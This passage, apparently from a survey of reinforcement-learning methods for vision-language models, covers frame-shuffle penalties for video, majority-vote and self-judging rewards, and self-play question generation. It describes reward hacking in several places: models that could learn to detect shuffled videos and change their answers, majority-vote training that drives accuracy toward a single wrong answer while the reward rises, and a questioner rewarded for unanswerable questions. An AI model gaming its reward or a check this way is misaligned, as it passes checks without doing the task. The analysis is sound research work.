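For video, the order of the frames can be the evidence. A single frame of a hand on a door may not show whether the person is opening or closing it. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about videos and penalised correct answers that stayed the same when the frames were in random order. The reward is

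reward = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh

where a is 1 for a correct answer and f is 1 for correct formatting. The indicator h is 1 if the answer is correct and the model gives the same answer to the shuffled video. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. For correctly formatted responses, the possible rewards are:

| Answer to the ordered video | Answer to the shuffled video | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
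| Right | Different | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | The same | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Either | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At λ = 1, a wrong answer earns slightly more than a right answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled, and at λ = 2 it earns much more. This makes sense only if every right answer depends on the order of the frames. If someone in a video wears a red coat throughout and the question asks about its colour, the model earns more for naming the wrong colour than for answering "red" both before and after shuffling.

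### A sudden rise in unchanged answers

Xu measured the shortcut with 640 five-option questions from NExT-QA, a dataset of questions about everyday videos. The 640 questions ask about the order or progress of events, and none appeared in training. The shortcut score is the share of answers that stay the same after shuffling.

Without a penalty, the score was between 0.75 and 0.78 for roughly the first 16 steps. It then rose to about 0.91 by around step 24 and stayed there. A second run with a different random seed rose over the same steps and levelled off at 0.90. Xu interprets the rise as the sudden onset of a visual shortcut.

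The rise in the shortcut score appears to be real for this model and training set, but it has other possible explanations. Three quarters of the answers already stayed the same after shuffling at the start, so the model was never very sensitive to frame order. If the separate frames contain enough evidence for most of the questions, a model that gets better at reading frames will answer both the ordered and shuffled versions correctly more often, which will raise its score. Learning the answer format could have the same effect if the scoring program counts an unreadable response as a changed answer. Xu reports neither accuracy before the rise nor the share of readable answers.

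The run with λ = 1 gives another reason for doubt. Its score rose to 0.89, nearly as high as without a penalty, before falling to 0.67. But from the first step, right answers that stayed right after shuffling received no more reward than wrong ones. Something other than the reward for a shortcut therefore probably contributed to the early rise.

### Where the lost answers went

Once the scores had levelled off, a stronger penalty gave a lower shortcut score but also lower accuracy:

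| λ | Shortcut score | Accuracy | Right and unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Xu points out that accuracy fell much less than the shortcut score between λ = 0 and λ = 2 (0.27 versus 0.43). In Xu's view, the penalty removed the accuracy that came from the shortcut and left the part that depended on watching the video.

These figures are enough to work out all four combinations of right or wrong and changed or unchanged:

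| λ | Right, unchanged | Right, changed | Wrong, unchanged | Wrong, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, the share of answers that were right and stayed right after shuffling fell by 40 points. Right answers that depend on frame order, which the penalty is meant to produce, rose by only 13 points, and wrong answers rose by the other 27. Most of the drop in the shortcut score at λ = 2 therefore comes from cases where the model answers the ordered video wrongly and gives a different answer to the shuffled one. The reward encourages this because a wrong answer avoids the penalty.

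Even the gain of 13 points may overstate how much better the model follows events. A shuffled video is easy to recognise because people and objects jump from place to place. A model could learn to answer the ordered video normally and change its answer whenever it detects the jumps. This would earn the full reward and also improve the shortcut score, which uses the same kind of shuffling as the penalty. A better test would use damage the model had not seen in training, such as missing or reversed frames.

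### Early and late penalties

Xu also varied when the penalty began. Each new run started from one of three points in the run without a penalty and trained for 50 steps with λ = 1. When the penalty began before the shortcut score rose, the score fell to 0.60. When it began during the rise, the score ended at about 0.74 to 0.78. When it began after the score had levelled off, the score stayed between about 0.78 and 0.88.

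Xu concludes that there is a critical window for intervention. The late run started from a higher score, which explains part of the difference, but its score also seems to have fallen more slowly. A simple reason is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every rollout is right and unchanged, and more groups contain different outcomes before the rise.

A late penalty may therefore still work, but slowly. In the longer run with λ = 1 throughout, the score did fall after reaching 0.89. Fifty steps are too few to tell whether the late run would have caught up. Each timing and each penalty strength also appears to have been tested in only one run.

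The study is a single-author preprint on one model with one kind of penalty. Xu describes it as a detailed case study and does not claim that the timing or size of the effects would carry over to other models. The advice to add such a penalty early is reasonable to try, but the accuracy figures suggest the penalty's form needs to change first.

### Questions that do not need frame order

Xu treats an answer that stays the same after the frames are shuffled as a sign that the model did not use the video. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, point out that shuffling does not necessarily remove the information needed to answer. For example, if one frame shows a full glass and another an empty one, the model can still work out which came first.

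They compared accuracy on ordered and shuffled frames for four models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, before and after several kinds of GRPO training. Their tests included temporal questions from NExT-QA. In 38 of 41 comparisons, the 95% interval for the advantage of ordered frames included zero. The intervals were typically about 10 points wide, so order may still have helped, but the results make it hard to assume that a right answer to such questions normally requires the order of the frames.

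Their results on the effect of training are mixed. When they trained the 8B model on simulated collisions with a reward for correct answers and formatting, its accuracy without video rose from 17.1% to 27.6% on 105 questions about such scenes. Either better guessing or better formatting could explain this. A 4B model trained the same way became more dependent on frame order and ended 12.4 points more accurate with ordered frames than with shuffled ones. So training with an ordinary reward does not always make a model ignore time.

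Other methods compare ordered and shuffled videos without favouring wrong answers. *Video-R1* (2025) gives correct answers a bonus when the policy does better on ordered frames than on shuffled ones. Otherwise, correct answers receive only their normal reward.

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models*, subtract the reward that the policy earns on shuffled frames:

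r_T = r(ordered) − r(shuffled)

The policy answers the shuffled video once, and the reward for that answer is the baseline subtracted from the reward of every rollout on the ordered video. Ignoring formatting, if the shuffled answer is right, a right answer to the ordered video gets 0 and a wrong one gets −1. If the shuffled answer is wrong, a right answer to the ordered video gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Either way, a right answer gets one point more than a wrong answer to the same question, which is not true of the penalty with λ = 1 or 2.

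Subtracting the same number from every reward in a group would have no effect in GRPO, because the group's mean falls by the same amount. The method therefore normalises rewards over all the questions in a batch. Right answers to questions that don't depend on frame order then get a smaller advantage than right answers to questions that do, and that advantage can even be negative. On five benchmarks of videos from wearable cameras, a 3B model trained this way averaged 44.7%, compared with 41.4% for GRPO. This comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the subtraction and how much from the new normalisation.

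Another option is to choose better questions. *EvoVid* (2026) rewards a question-writing model for questions whose answers depend on frame order, which raised the average score on six benchmarks by 0.7%.

Even with suitable questions, a model can be sensitive to damage to the image and still misread it. Lan and colleagues found that models often report objects that aren't there because the rest of the scene suggests them. Hiding the scene would change such an answer, so PAPO could reward it. Similarly, a model that always mistakes opening a door for closing it, and vice versa, will change its answer when the video runs backwards, but both answers will be wrong.

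Sadhu and Cooper suggest a reward that gives credit only when the order of events changes the correct answer. Each training video would need a second version, with the events in a different but equally plausible order and a different correct answer. This would be the video equivalent of the twin scenes that Ye and colleagues built. Adding pairs in which the order changes but the answer stays the same would catch a model that had only learned to react to reordering.

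## MM-UPT: majority vote in place of correct answers

PAPO and the video penalty still need a known correct answer to every training question. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*. In their method, MM-UPT (multi-modal unsupervised post-training), the policy answers each question several times and the most common answer counts as correct. The model generates the reward entirely by itself, so nothing outside it can correct a mistake that most of its answers share.

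### Agreement as the reward

For each image and question, the policy writes G responses, and a simple program extracts their final answers a_1, …, a_G. The most frequent answer, a*, becomes the pseudo-label, and the reward is

r_i = 1 if a_i = a*, and 0 otherwise

GRPO then calculates advantages from these rewards in the usual way.

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K and two larger sets of visual mathematics questions, GeoQA (8,000 questions) and MMR1 (7,000, including some about charts), and hid the answers. The untrained model averaged 49.47 on four benchmarks (MathVision, MathVerse, MathVista and WeMath). These are the averages after training:

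| Training questions | Majority vote | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 51.23 | 53.22 |
| GeoQA | 51.97 | 51.65 |
| MMR1 | 53.17 | 53.17 |

With MMR1 as training data, majority voting matched GRPO with correct answers overall, but the gains differed by benchmark. Majority voting raised scores on MathVista and WeMath, where the untrained model scored above 60, by 6.6 and 5.9 points. On MathVision, where the untrained model scored 24.9, it raised the score by 1.3 points, compared with 4.1 for training with correct answers.

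The method also raised the 3B model's average from 39.0 to 41.7 after training on Geometry3K. When the 7B model wrote its own questions about the training images, it scored 52.2 to 52.7, similar to its results with the original questions.

*When Models Judge Themselves* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retested MM-UPT on five benchmarks and found a larger gap between the majority vote and correct answers. Training with the vote raised the 7B model's average by 0.8 to 1.5 points, while training with correct answers raised it by 2.9 to 3.1. The paper proposes a rival method, but its result is still a reason not to treat the vote as equal to correct answers.

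MM-UPT also tests the trained models on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and MMVP, a test of visual details that VLMs often miss. Scores fell after majority-vote training in five of six comparisons, by up to 3.1 points. The mathematics gains therefore do not seem to reflect better perception in general.

### Five votes on a yes/no question

Wei and colleagues explain the method with a simple case. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each response is correct with probability p, independently of the others. With five responses, the majority is correct with probability

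10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This is 68% when p is 0.6 and 32% when p is 0.4. With 25 responses, the figures are 85% and 15%. Voting therefore increases accuracy if p is above 0.5 and reduces it if p is below 0.5.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes if the other votes are split among several wrong answers. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained 7B model's most common answer was correct for only 36.3% of a batch of Geometry3K questions, yet training by vote on Geometry3K still improved the model's benchmark scores.

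A wrong pseudo-label also does less damage when answers are scattered. If two of eight responses agree on a wrong answer, one is correct, and the other five each give a different wrong answer, those five still get a reward of 0, as they would with the correct label. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) therefore measures both the share of questions with a correct pseudo-label and the share of responses that get the same reward as they would with the correct label.

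The assumption of independence is harder to defend. All the responses come from one model, so if that model misreads an image, most of them will contain the same error. An average accuracy of 60% might come from a model that is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. A majority vote over five responses would then be correct on 99% of the first half and 16% of the second, or 57.7% overall, which is worse than a single response. With 25 responses, overall accuracy falls to 51%.

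### A square inside a square

Wu and colleagues give an example of a misreading that persisted after training. A figure shows a square with sides of 9 feet, and the corners of a tilted square, ABCD, divide each side into lengths of 3 and 6 feet. The question asks for the area of ABCD. Each side of ABCD is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 6 feet, so the area is 3² + 6² = 45 square feet.

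Before training, the model took AB for a 3-foot piece of the outer square's side, decided that the inner square had sides of 6 feet, and answered 36. Suppose that six of eight responses make this mistake and two are correct:

| Answer | Responses | Reward by vote | Advantage by vote | Advantage with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (wrong) | 6 | 1 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| 45 (correct) | 2 | 0 | −1.73 | +1.73 |

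The vote reverses the sign of every advantage, so training discourages the two correct responses most strongly. Sampling more responses does not help, because a larger vote more reliably selects the policy's most probable answer, which is wrong here. If the policy answers 36 with probability 0.75 and 45 otherwise, a vote over five responses selects 36 in 90% of cases, and a vote over 25 selects it in 99.7%.

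Responses can also agree without using the image. In the fruit-bowl example, the responses that counted the bananas gave 3, 2 and 4. A policy that always guessed the most likely number from the wording would agree with itself every time and earn the full reward. Where answers based on the image vary more than guesses do, a majority vote could favour guessing from the wording. This is an inference. Training on blank images would test it, but neither Wei and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues did so.

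### Harder questions

Wei and colleagues also trained the 7B model on ThinkLite-11K, a set of problems selected because the model rarely solved them. Its average score fell from 49.47 to 44.11, with losses on all four benchmarks. The questions themselves probably didn't cause the drop, because the dataset's creators used them with correct answers to train ThinkLite-VL-7B, which scored 52.63 in the same evaluation.

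The starting model matters too. In Wu and colleagues' tests, training by vote lowered Qwen2-VL-2B's score from 12.8 to 9.6 on MathVision and from 6.8 to 4.2 on DynaMath, a benchmark that varies the numbers and figures in each problem. The 2B model was usually wrong to begin with, which could explain its losses. But the much stronger Qwen3-VL-8B also lost 1.3 points on MathVision and 1.4 on DynaMath. Its MathVision loss amounts to only about four answers, because the test has 304 problems.

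Wei and colleagues recommend that developers first train a model with labels and use the vote only to refine it afterwards. This advice is sensible, but it means that the method is least reliable on new kinds of question, where labels are also hardest to find.

### Reward up, accuracy down

When a wrong answer wins the vote, training makes it more likely, so it wins by a larger margin next time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer to a question towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

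The clearest measurement of this loop comes from text-only training. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on mathematics problems. The mean reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, apparently out of 2, with one point for agreement and one for formatting. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. In the last 50 steps, nearly every answer became "1", which was correct for about 2.4% of the problems.

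It is unclear whether anyone has made the same measurement on a VLM. Wei and colleagues report that the vote reward rose and entropy fell on MMR1, where benchmark accuracy also rose. But the reward would also rise and entropy would also fall if the model were converging on wrong answers. To tell which is happening, developers need correct answers for at least a sample of the questions, so they can compare the vote reward with true accuracy. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* treats a growing gap between the two as the sign of reward hacking.

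A wrong majority on each question does not explain why all questions end up with the same answer. Ye, Zhang and colleagues propose the following steps:

1. By chance or habit, one answer wins the vote on somewhat more questions than others do.
2. Training makes that answer more likely, and because all questions share the same weights, it becomes more likely everywhere.
3. It therefore wins on further questions, including ones where it is wrong.
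4. When all the responses agree, every advantage is zero, so training no longer changes anything.

Their proof uses a simplified model with one adjustable number per answer, shared by all questions. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) supports the second step with an intervention. Removing the shared direction of change from the updates prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

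A stronger model delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with majority voting and saw its accuracy rise from 76.3% to 79.8%, then fall to 75.1%. Stopping at the peak would have kept the gain, but finding the peak requires correct answers.

### The model as its own grader

Rewards can also come from having the model grade answers, rather than from counting them. Yiyang Zhou and colleagues introduced an early version for VLMs, Calibrated Self-Rewarding, in 2024. The model wrote several candidate responses, and the method scored each sentence by combining the model's own probability for it with a measure of how well it matched the image. Training then favoured the best candidates over the worst, and the cycle repeated. The image measure came from CLIP, a separate network, so the reward was only partly self-generated.

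Wei and colleagues compared MM-UPT with a method in which the VLM scored its own responses, without an outside model, and trained on pairs of the best and worst. Self-scoring averaged 50.3 to 51.2 on the four benchmarks, compared with 51.2 to 53.2 for MM-UPT. The two methods used different training algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how responses were graded.

Wu and colleagues combined voting and grading. Their judge is a copy of the starting model whose weights never change. It rates each response from 0 to 1, with a weight of 0.5 for the answer, 0.3 for the reasoning and 0.2 for correct use of the image. The reward, leaving out a penalty for bad formatting, is

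R_k = (c_k / n) × g(s_k)

where c_k is the number of responses that give the same answer as response k, n is the number of responses and s_k is the judge's score. The factor g is

g(s) = 1 + 0.2 σ(s − 0.95) − 0.2 σ(0.40 − s)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Because this curve is almost flat over such a short range, g only moves from 0.94 at the lowest score to 1.03 at the highest.

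The judge therefore has very little effect on the reward. In the square problem, suppose it gave every response with the wrong answer, 36, the lowest score and both responses with the correct answer, 45, the highest. The wrong answer would still receive a reward of 0.75 × 0.94 = 0.70, and the correct one 0.25 × 1.03 = 0.26. With eight responses, the number Wu and colleagues used, the judge can break a tie but can't overturn even a one-vote lead.

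### What the judge added

Despite this narrow range, the method did better than the vote. The 7B model's average over five benchmarks rose from 34.6 to between 37.0 and 37.9, compared with 35.4 to 36.1 with the vote and 37.5 to 37.7 with correct answers. Training took 1.4 times as long as with the vote. The method also improved both models that the vote had made worse and raised scores in five of the six comparisons on ChartQA and MMVP.

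Wu and colleagues tested the parts separately on MathVision and DynaMath:

| Reward | Average of the two |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.65 |
| Majority vote | 24.45 |
| Share of votes alone | 22.85 |
| Judge's score alone | 24.20 |
| Share of votes and judge | 26.90 |
| The same with a different advantage formula | 27.55 |

Combining the judge's score with the vote share raised the average by four points, which is surprising because the judge changes the reward by at most 10%. In ordinary GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation could explain the gain. When all eight responses agree, their vote shares are identical and only the judge's scores differ, so the division turns tiny differences into full-sized advantages. But the advantage formula in the last row omits that division, so this cannot explain the complete method's result.

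The curves for training on MMR1 show MathVision accuracy, entropy and response length, but not the accuracy of the pseudo-labels. With majority voting alone, entropy fell sharply as answers that were common early in training came to dominate. Adding the judge kept entropy and length steadier. With the judge's score as the only reward, training became unstable and responses grew longer.

The judge only partly preserved variety in the model's answers. Wu and colleagues found that at least one of ten attempts was correct on 57% of problems for the untrained model, 48% for the vote-trained model and 54% for the judge-trained model. Training with correct answers also lowered the figure, to 53%, so some loss of variety is normal.

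### Does freezing the judge bring back a fixed scorer?

In principle, the drift argument discussed with Perception-R1 applies here too, because it holds for any judge that stays fixed while the policy changes. Training on the judge's score alone led to longer, unstable responses. This would be expected from a policy that exploits a fixed scorer, although Wu and colleagues did not check whether the extra text was useful. In the combined reward, the narrow range of g limits both how much a policy can gain by fooling the judge and how much the judge can correct.

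Errors that the policy and judge share are a more immediate concern, because both began as the same model. In the square problem, the judge also scored the wrong answer relatively high, and the model still answered 36 after training.

A test on Geometry3K questions suggests that such cases are common. Before training, the most common answer matched the judge's top choice on 41.2% of questions. After training, the two matched on 73.8%, but the most common answer was correct on only 48.6%. The vote and the judge must therefore have agreed on a wrong answer for at least 25% of the questions. Wu and colleagues see the rising agreement as a sign that the two signals support each other. It also means that the judge adds less independent information as training goes on.

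The paper acknowledges that the judge should raise its standards as the policy improves, but leaves this to future work. It does not compare a frozen judge with an updated one, so the effect of freezing the judge is unknown.

### Repairing the vote

A simple remedy is to discard questions where the winning answer has too small a share of the votes. This removes many doubtful labels, but a confident misreading passes the filter, as in the square problem, where 36 has 75% of the votes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that removing the wrong pseudo-labels made training stable, which confirms that they cause much of the damage, but the experiment used correct answers to identify the wrong labels.

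Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, hold a second vote after making the model temporarily less sure of itself. They copy the policy, train the copy for one step to make its most confident words less likely, and sample again. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest value of

2 p₀ p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are its shares of the first and second votes. Suppose that 36 falls from six votes in eight to one, while 45 rises from two to four. The values are then 0.21 for 36 and 0.33 for 45, so the correct answer wins. If the copy misreads the figure as often as the original, nothing changes.

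In text-only tests, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 50.2 over eight benchmarks when trained with a single vote, 50.9 with the second vote added, and 53.5 when trained with correct answers.

Tools can supply evidence from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to answers that pass a tool check. This should catch calculation errors, but the calculation in the square problem, 6² = 36, is correct, so it would pass a check of the arithmetic alone.

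In OM-GRPO, Ye, Zhang and colleagues still base the reward on the vote, but they exclude the tokens of the final answer from the update. The policy can no longer increase its reward simply by making "1" a more likely answer, and has to change the reasoning that leads to the answer. When they gave the answer tokens half of the usual update, accuracy gradually declined, and at three quarters it collapsed quickly.

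With Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, the complete method averaged 43.25 over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.42 for majority vote and 43.90 for correct answers. Part of the gain over majority vote comes from an additional step in which the model compares pairs of its own solutions. Sampling more responses was a poor substitute for this step, since without it, going from 16 to 64 per question took 3.5 times as long and slightly lowered the 1.7B model's average, from 34.66 to 34.42.

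Skipping the answer tokens prevents the collapse onto a single answer but does not correct the pseudo-labels. This could be a serious limitation for VLMs, because a misreading usually appears in the reasoning. In the square problem, the false length of AB comes before the final answer, so the update would still make that false length more likely whenever 36 won the vote.

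## VisPlay, Vision-Zero and VQS: models that make their own questions

MM-UPT doesn't need correct answers, but most of its tests still used questions from existing datasets. A model that writes its own questions can train on any collection of images, and the questions can get harder as the model improves. However, these questions have no answer key. VisPlay gets its answers by a vote among the model's own responses. Vision-Zero uses a game in which the correct answer is fixed before play begins. In VQS, a program calculates the answer from facts the model reads from the image.

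### A questioner and a solver

*VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one VLM and a set of unlabelled images. One copy, the questioner, writes questions about an image, and the other, the solver, answers them. Each round first trains the questioner while the solver stays fixed, then trains the solver on the new questions.

The questioner writes G questions about an image, and the solver answers each one several times. If c is the share of responses that give the most common answer, the reward for a correctly formatted question is

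r = max(0, 1 − |2c − 1| − λs/G)

The term 1 − |2c − 1| measures difficulty. It is 1 when half of the responses agree and 0 when all of them do, so easy questions get no reward. The last term penalises repetition, where s is the number of questions in the same cluster, including the question itself, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each cluster groups questions with similar wording, as measured by BLEU, which is based on how many runs of words two texts share.

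Here is an invented group of four questions about the fruit bowl, with λ = 0.5 and ten answers to each question:

| Question | Most common answer | Difficulty | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a banana in the bowl? | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| How many bananas are in the bowl? | 6 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| How many bananas are in this bowl? | 6 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
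| How many grams does the fruit weigh? | 5 of 10 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The last question gets the highest reward, although nobody could answer it from a photograph. The difficulty term only measures disagreement, and an ambiguous or unanswerable question can produce as much of that as a hard one. A trivia question that doesn't need the image could also get a high reward. The repetition penalty compares only questions about the same image, so the questioner could ask how much the contents weigh for every image without increasing its penalty.

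The solver trains with GRPO on questions with c between 0.25 and 0.75, using the most common answer as the pseudo-label. The questioner's reward is highest when barely half of the responses agree, but a majority vote also tends to be least reliable at that level of agreement.

### Results with and without HallusionBench

He and colleagues report that the average over seven benchmarks rose from 30.6 to 47.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 40.4 to 48.6 for the 7B version and from 43.6 to 45.7 for MiMo-VL-7B. Several of these averages do not match the individual scores in the same table. For MiMo, the plain mean of the seven scores falls from 52.4 to 51.3.

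HallusionBench also distorts the overall results. As in the Vision-SR1 tests, the untrained 3B model scored well below chance on it (32.8), so part of the rise to 90.5 probably comes from better answer formatting. The next table shows HallusionBench separately from the plain mean of the other six benchmarks. "Untrained questioner" means that only the solver learned.

| Model | HallusionBench, before and after | Other six, before | Untrained questioner | VisPlay, round 3 |
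|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.8 → 90.5 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.9 → 92.3 | 36.0 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 87.2 → 74.6 | 46.6 | 43.8 | 47.5 |

The 7B model gained 6.9 points on the other six benchmarks, and it gained 4.8 points even with an untrained questioner. Training the questioner seems to have mattered more for the other two models.

He and colleagues also trained the two Qwen models with ordinary GRPO on the questions and answers that came with the images. They describe VisPlay as competitive with this, but this claim again depends on the HallusionBench scores. On the other six benchmarks, the models trained with the supplied answers averaged 43.7 at 3B and 48.0 at 7B, 1.8 and 5.2 points higher than with VisPlay.

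### Label accuracy over three rounds

To track label quality, He and colleagues had the questioner from each round write questions about the same 200 images. A separate language model, ChatGLM-Flash, estimated how many pseudo-labels were correct.

| Questions from round | Untrained solver correct | Solver entering the round correct | Pseudo-labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 72.0% |
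| 2 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 36.0% | 41.5% | 61.0% |

In the third round, the vote was still more accurate than a single answer, which would explain why the solver kept learning from it. But if the columns are comparable, its advantage had shrunk from 33 points to 19.5.

He et al. attribute the fall in label accuracy to harder questions. The questions did get harder, but the untrained solver's accuracy fell by only 3 points while label accuracy fell by 11. Perhaps the questioner was also finding more questions to which the solver repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, or questions with no clear answer. Only human review could distinguish these from questions that are simply hard.

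### How the questions decline

In *RISE*, Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a questioner and solver without any quality control and measured the share of questions that were valid and had a correct pseudo-label. That share fell below 10% late in training with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ended at around 30% with the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B.

The surviving questions also narrowed to fewer types, mostly counting and numerical estimates. Many asked for a quantity or physical value that could not be determined from a single picture. Xu, Miao and colleagues explain, as the fruit-weight example suggests, that the solver's answers to estimation questions vary widely, so these questions are an easy way to earn the difficulty reward.

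RISE, their method from May 2026, adds two checks to the questioner's reward:

r = min(c, 1 − c) + 0.2v + 0.2b

The current solver sets v to 1 if it judges that the question can be answered from the image alone, is well formed, and tests the skill the questioner has declared. The six skills include fine-grained perception, logical reasoning, and mathematics with counting. The bonus b rewards questions on skills that recent questions have tested less often than average. If recent questions average 100 per skill and only 40 tested logical reasoning, b for a new logical reasoning question is (100 − 40)/100 = 0.6. Questions on skills at or above the average get no bonus.

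If we ignore the bonus, the question about the fruit's weight now earns 0.5, and the one about the number of bananas earns 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. But the validity term is so small that an unanswerable question that splits the solver evenly still earns more than a valid question whose most common answer has more than 70% of the votes. RISE therefore needs a second safeguard, so it trains the solver only on questions that pass the validity check and whose majority answer the supervisor also accepts.

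RISE switches between the two roles every 5 training steps instead of every 20, so that each adapts to a more recent version of the other. These are average scores on seven benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which started at 48.2:

| Training | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow switching, no supervisor | 49.6 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| Fast switching, no supervisor | 50.4 | 50.4 | 44.9 |
| Fast switching with supervisor | 50.6 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
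| The same with the skill bonus (RISE) | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.3 |

Fast switching makes the model both improve and deteriorate faster. Without a supervisor, fast switching left the model worse than before training, while with slow switching its performance only levelled off. The stronger Qwen3-VL-8B did not collapse without the supervisor, but its final score was 56.2, compared with 57.4 with the full method.

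The supervisor shares the solver's weights, so it may accept the solver's misreadings. It rejected about 90% of the examples that Qwen3.5-Plus, another Qwen model, judged to be bad, and about 70% of the examples it rejected were bad by the same standard. If half of 100 candidates were bad, 5 bad and about 31 good ones would pass, so about 14% of the training examples would still be bad. These rates stayed fairly steady during training, which is evidence that the questioner did not gradually learn to produce bad examples that the supervisor accepts. The test would miss errors that both Qwen models make.

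Xu, Miao and colleagues also compare RISE with MM-Zero, a March 2026 method that trains without real images and that they class among the methods that switch roles slowly. On Qwen3-VL-8B, MM-Zero's reported results range from a gain of 8.1 points on MathVision to a loss of 0.5 on MathVista. RISE gained more on six of the seven benchmarks, but the figures come from separate papers with different settings. Training without real images removes the need to collect them, but it does not by itself stop a question writer from favouring questions that merely confuse the solver.

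### An error planted in a description

One way to avoid the vote is to create the answer before the question. ViCrit (2025), which *Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) discusses alongside its own method, is probably the simplest example. It changes one visual detail in a human-written paragraph about an image, then trains a VLM with GRPO to find the changed phrase. If "a green apple beside the bananas" becomes "a red apple beside the bananas", the model earns the reward only by returning the exact changed phrase.

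No judge has to look at the image, because the program that made the change records where it is. But the original descriptions are still external visual labels. If a description already contained a mistake, a model that found it would earn no reward. A planted detail may also sound odd enough that a model could find it from the text alone, much as a text-only classifier could identify the artificial questions in MM-UPD.

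### One round of "Who Is the Spy?"

Vision-Zero, from September 2025, builds a game around a difference between two images. Four civilians see the original picture and one spy sees an altered version. The same model plays all five players, and each player knows its role.

Suppose the civilians see a red cube, a blue sphere and two grey cylinders. The spy's picture has a purple cylinder in place of the red cube and a yellow cube in place of the blue sphere. The players take turns giving a one-sentence clue, and everyone sees the earlier clues. If a civilian mentions the red cube, the spy can tell that its picture lacks one and choose a safer clue about the grey cylinders. After two rounds of clues, the civilians vote on who the spy is.

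Let v_s be the number of votes against the spy, v_j the number against civilian j, and v̄ the average number against a civilian. The rewards for the clues are

r_spy = −0.1 (v_s − v̄)

r_j = 0.025 (v_s − v̄) − 0.1 (v_j − v̄)

If three civilians vote for the spy and one votes for civilian A, v̄ is 0.25 and the rewards are:

| Player | Votes received | Clue reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spy | 3 | −0.275 |
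| Civilian A | 1 | −0.006 |
| Each other civilian | 0 | +0.094 |

These rewards add up to zero, so any gain for the spy is a loss for the civilians. Training also subtracts each role's running average from its reward, because the two sides do not have equal chances of winning.

The votes have a separate reward: 1 for naming the spy, −1 for naming a civilian and −0.5 for answering "n/a". This part is ordinary RLVR, since it is known which player got the altered picture. Wang, Liu and colleagues say that the smaller penalty encourages players to admit uncertainty. But a civilian who picks at random among the other four players is right a quarter of the time, which also averages −0.5, so a civilian with any useful hint gets a higher average reward by guessing than by abstaining.

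Training alternates between giving clues and voting. It switches to clues when voters find the spy at least 90% of the time and rarely abstain, and back to voting when errors reach 40% or abstentions reach 50%. Improvement at either task makes the other harder. On LogicVista, final accuracy with alternating training was about 2 points higher than with training only on clues and 1 point higher than with training only on voting.

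### What the game improved

Wang, Liu and colleagues built 2,000 pairs of computer-generated scenes, 1,000 pairs of charts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had edited, and 1,000 pairs of real photographs from an existing editing dataset. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B won 71% of games against its untrained version, up from 50%.

The model's average on six mathematics and logic benchmarks rose from 41.1 to between 44.3 and 44.5, depending on which image set it had trained on. (The paper lists an average of 43.3 for the model trained on charts, but its six scores average 44.3.) On four benchmarks that depend more on vision, the average gain was only 1.0 to 1.6 points. The game contains no mathematics, so training on it seems to have improved general reasoning more than perception. InternVL3-8B, from a different model family, gained 1.8 points on the same mathematics and logic benchmarks.

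It is also unclear how much the spy has to look at its picture. The main text describes a slightly altered picture, but the printed instructions state that the spy's picture is completely blank. A spy with a blank picture would earn its reward by inventing plausible details from other players' clues. This resembles the mirages that Asadi and colleagues observed, and training would make such invention more likely.

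### Players who cooperate

Because one model plays every role, the players could in principle develop a private signal. Civilians might start every clue with the same unusual phrase, and voters could identify the spy as the player who left it out, without checking the image. The zero-sum reward discourages this because the spy sees the earlier clues and gains by copying the phrase.

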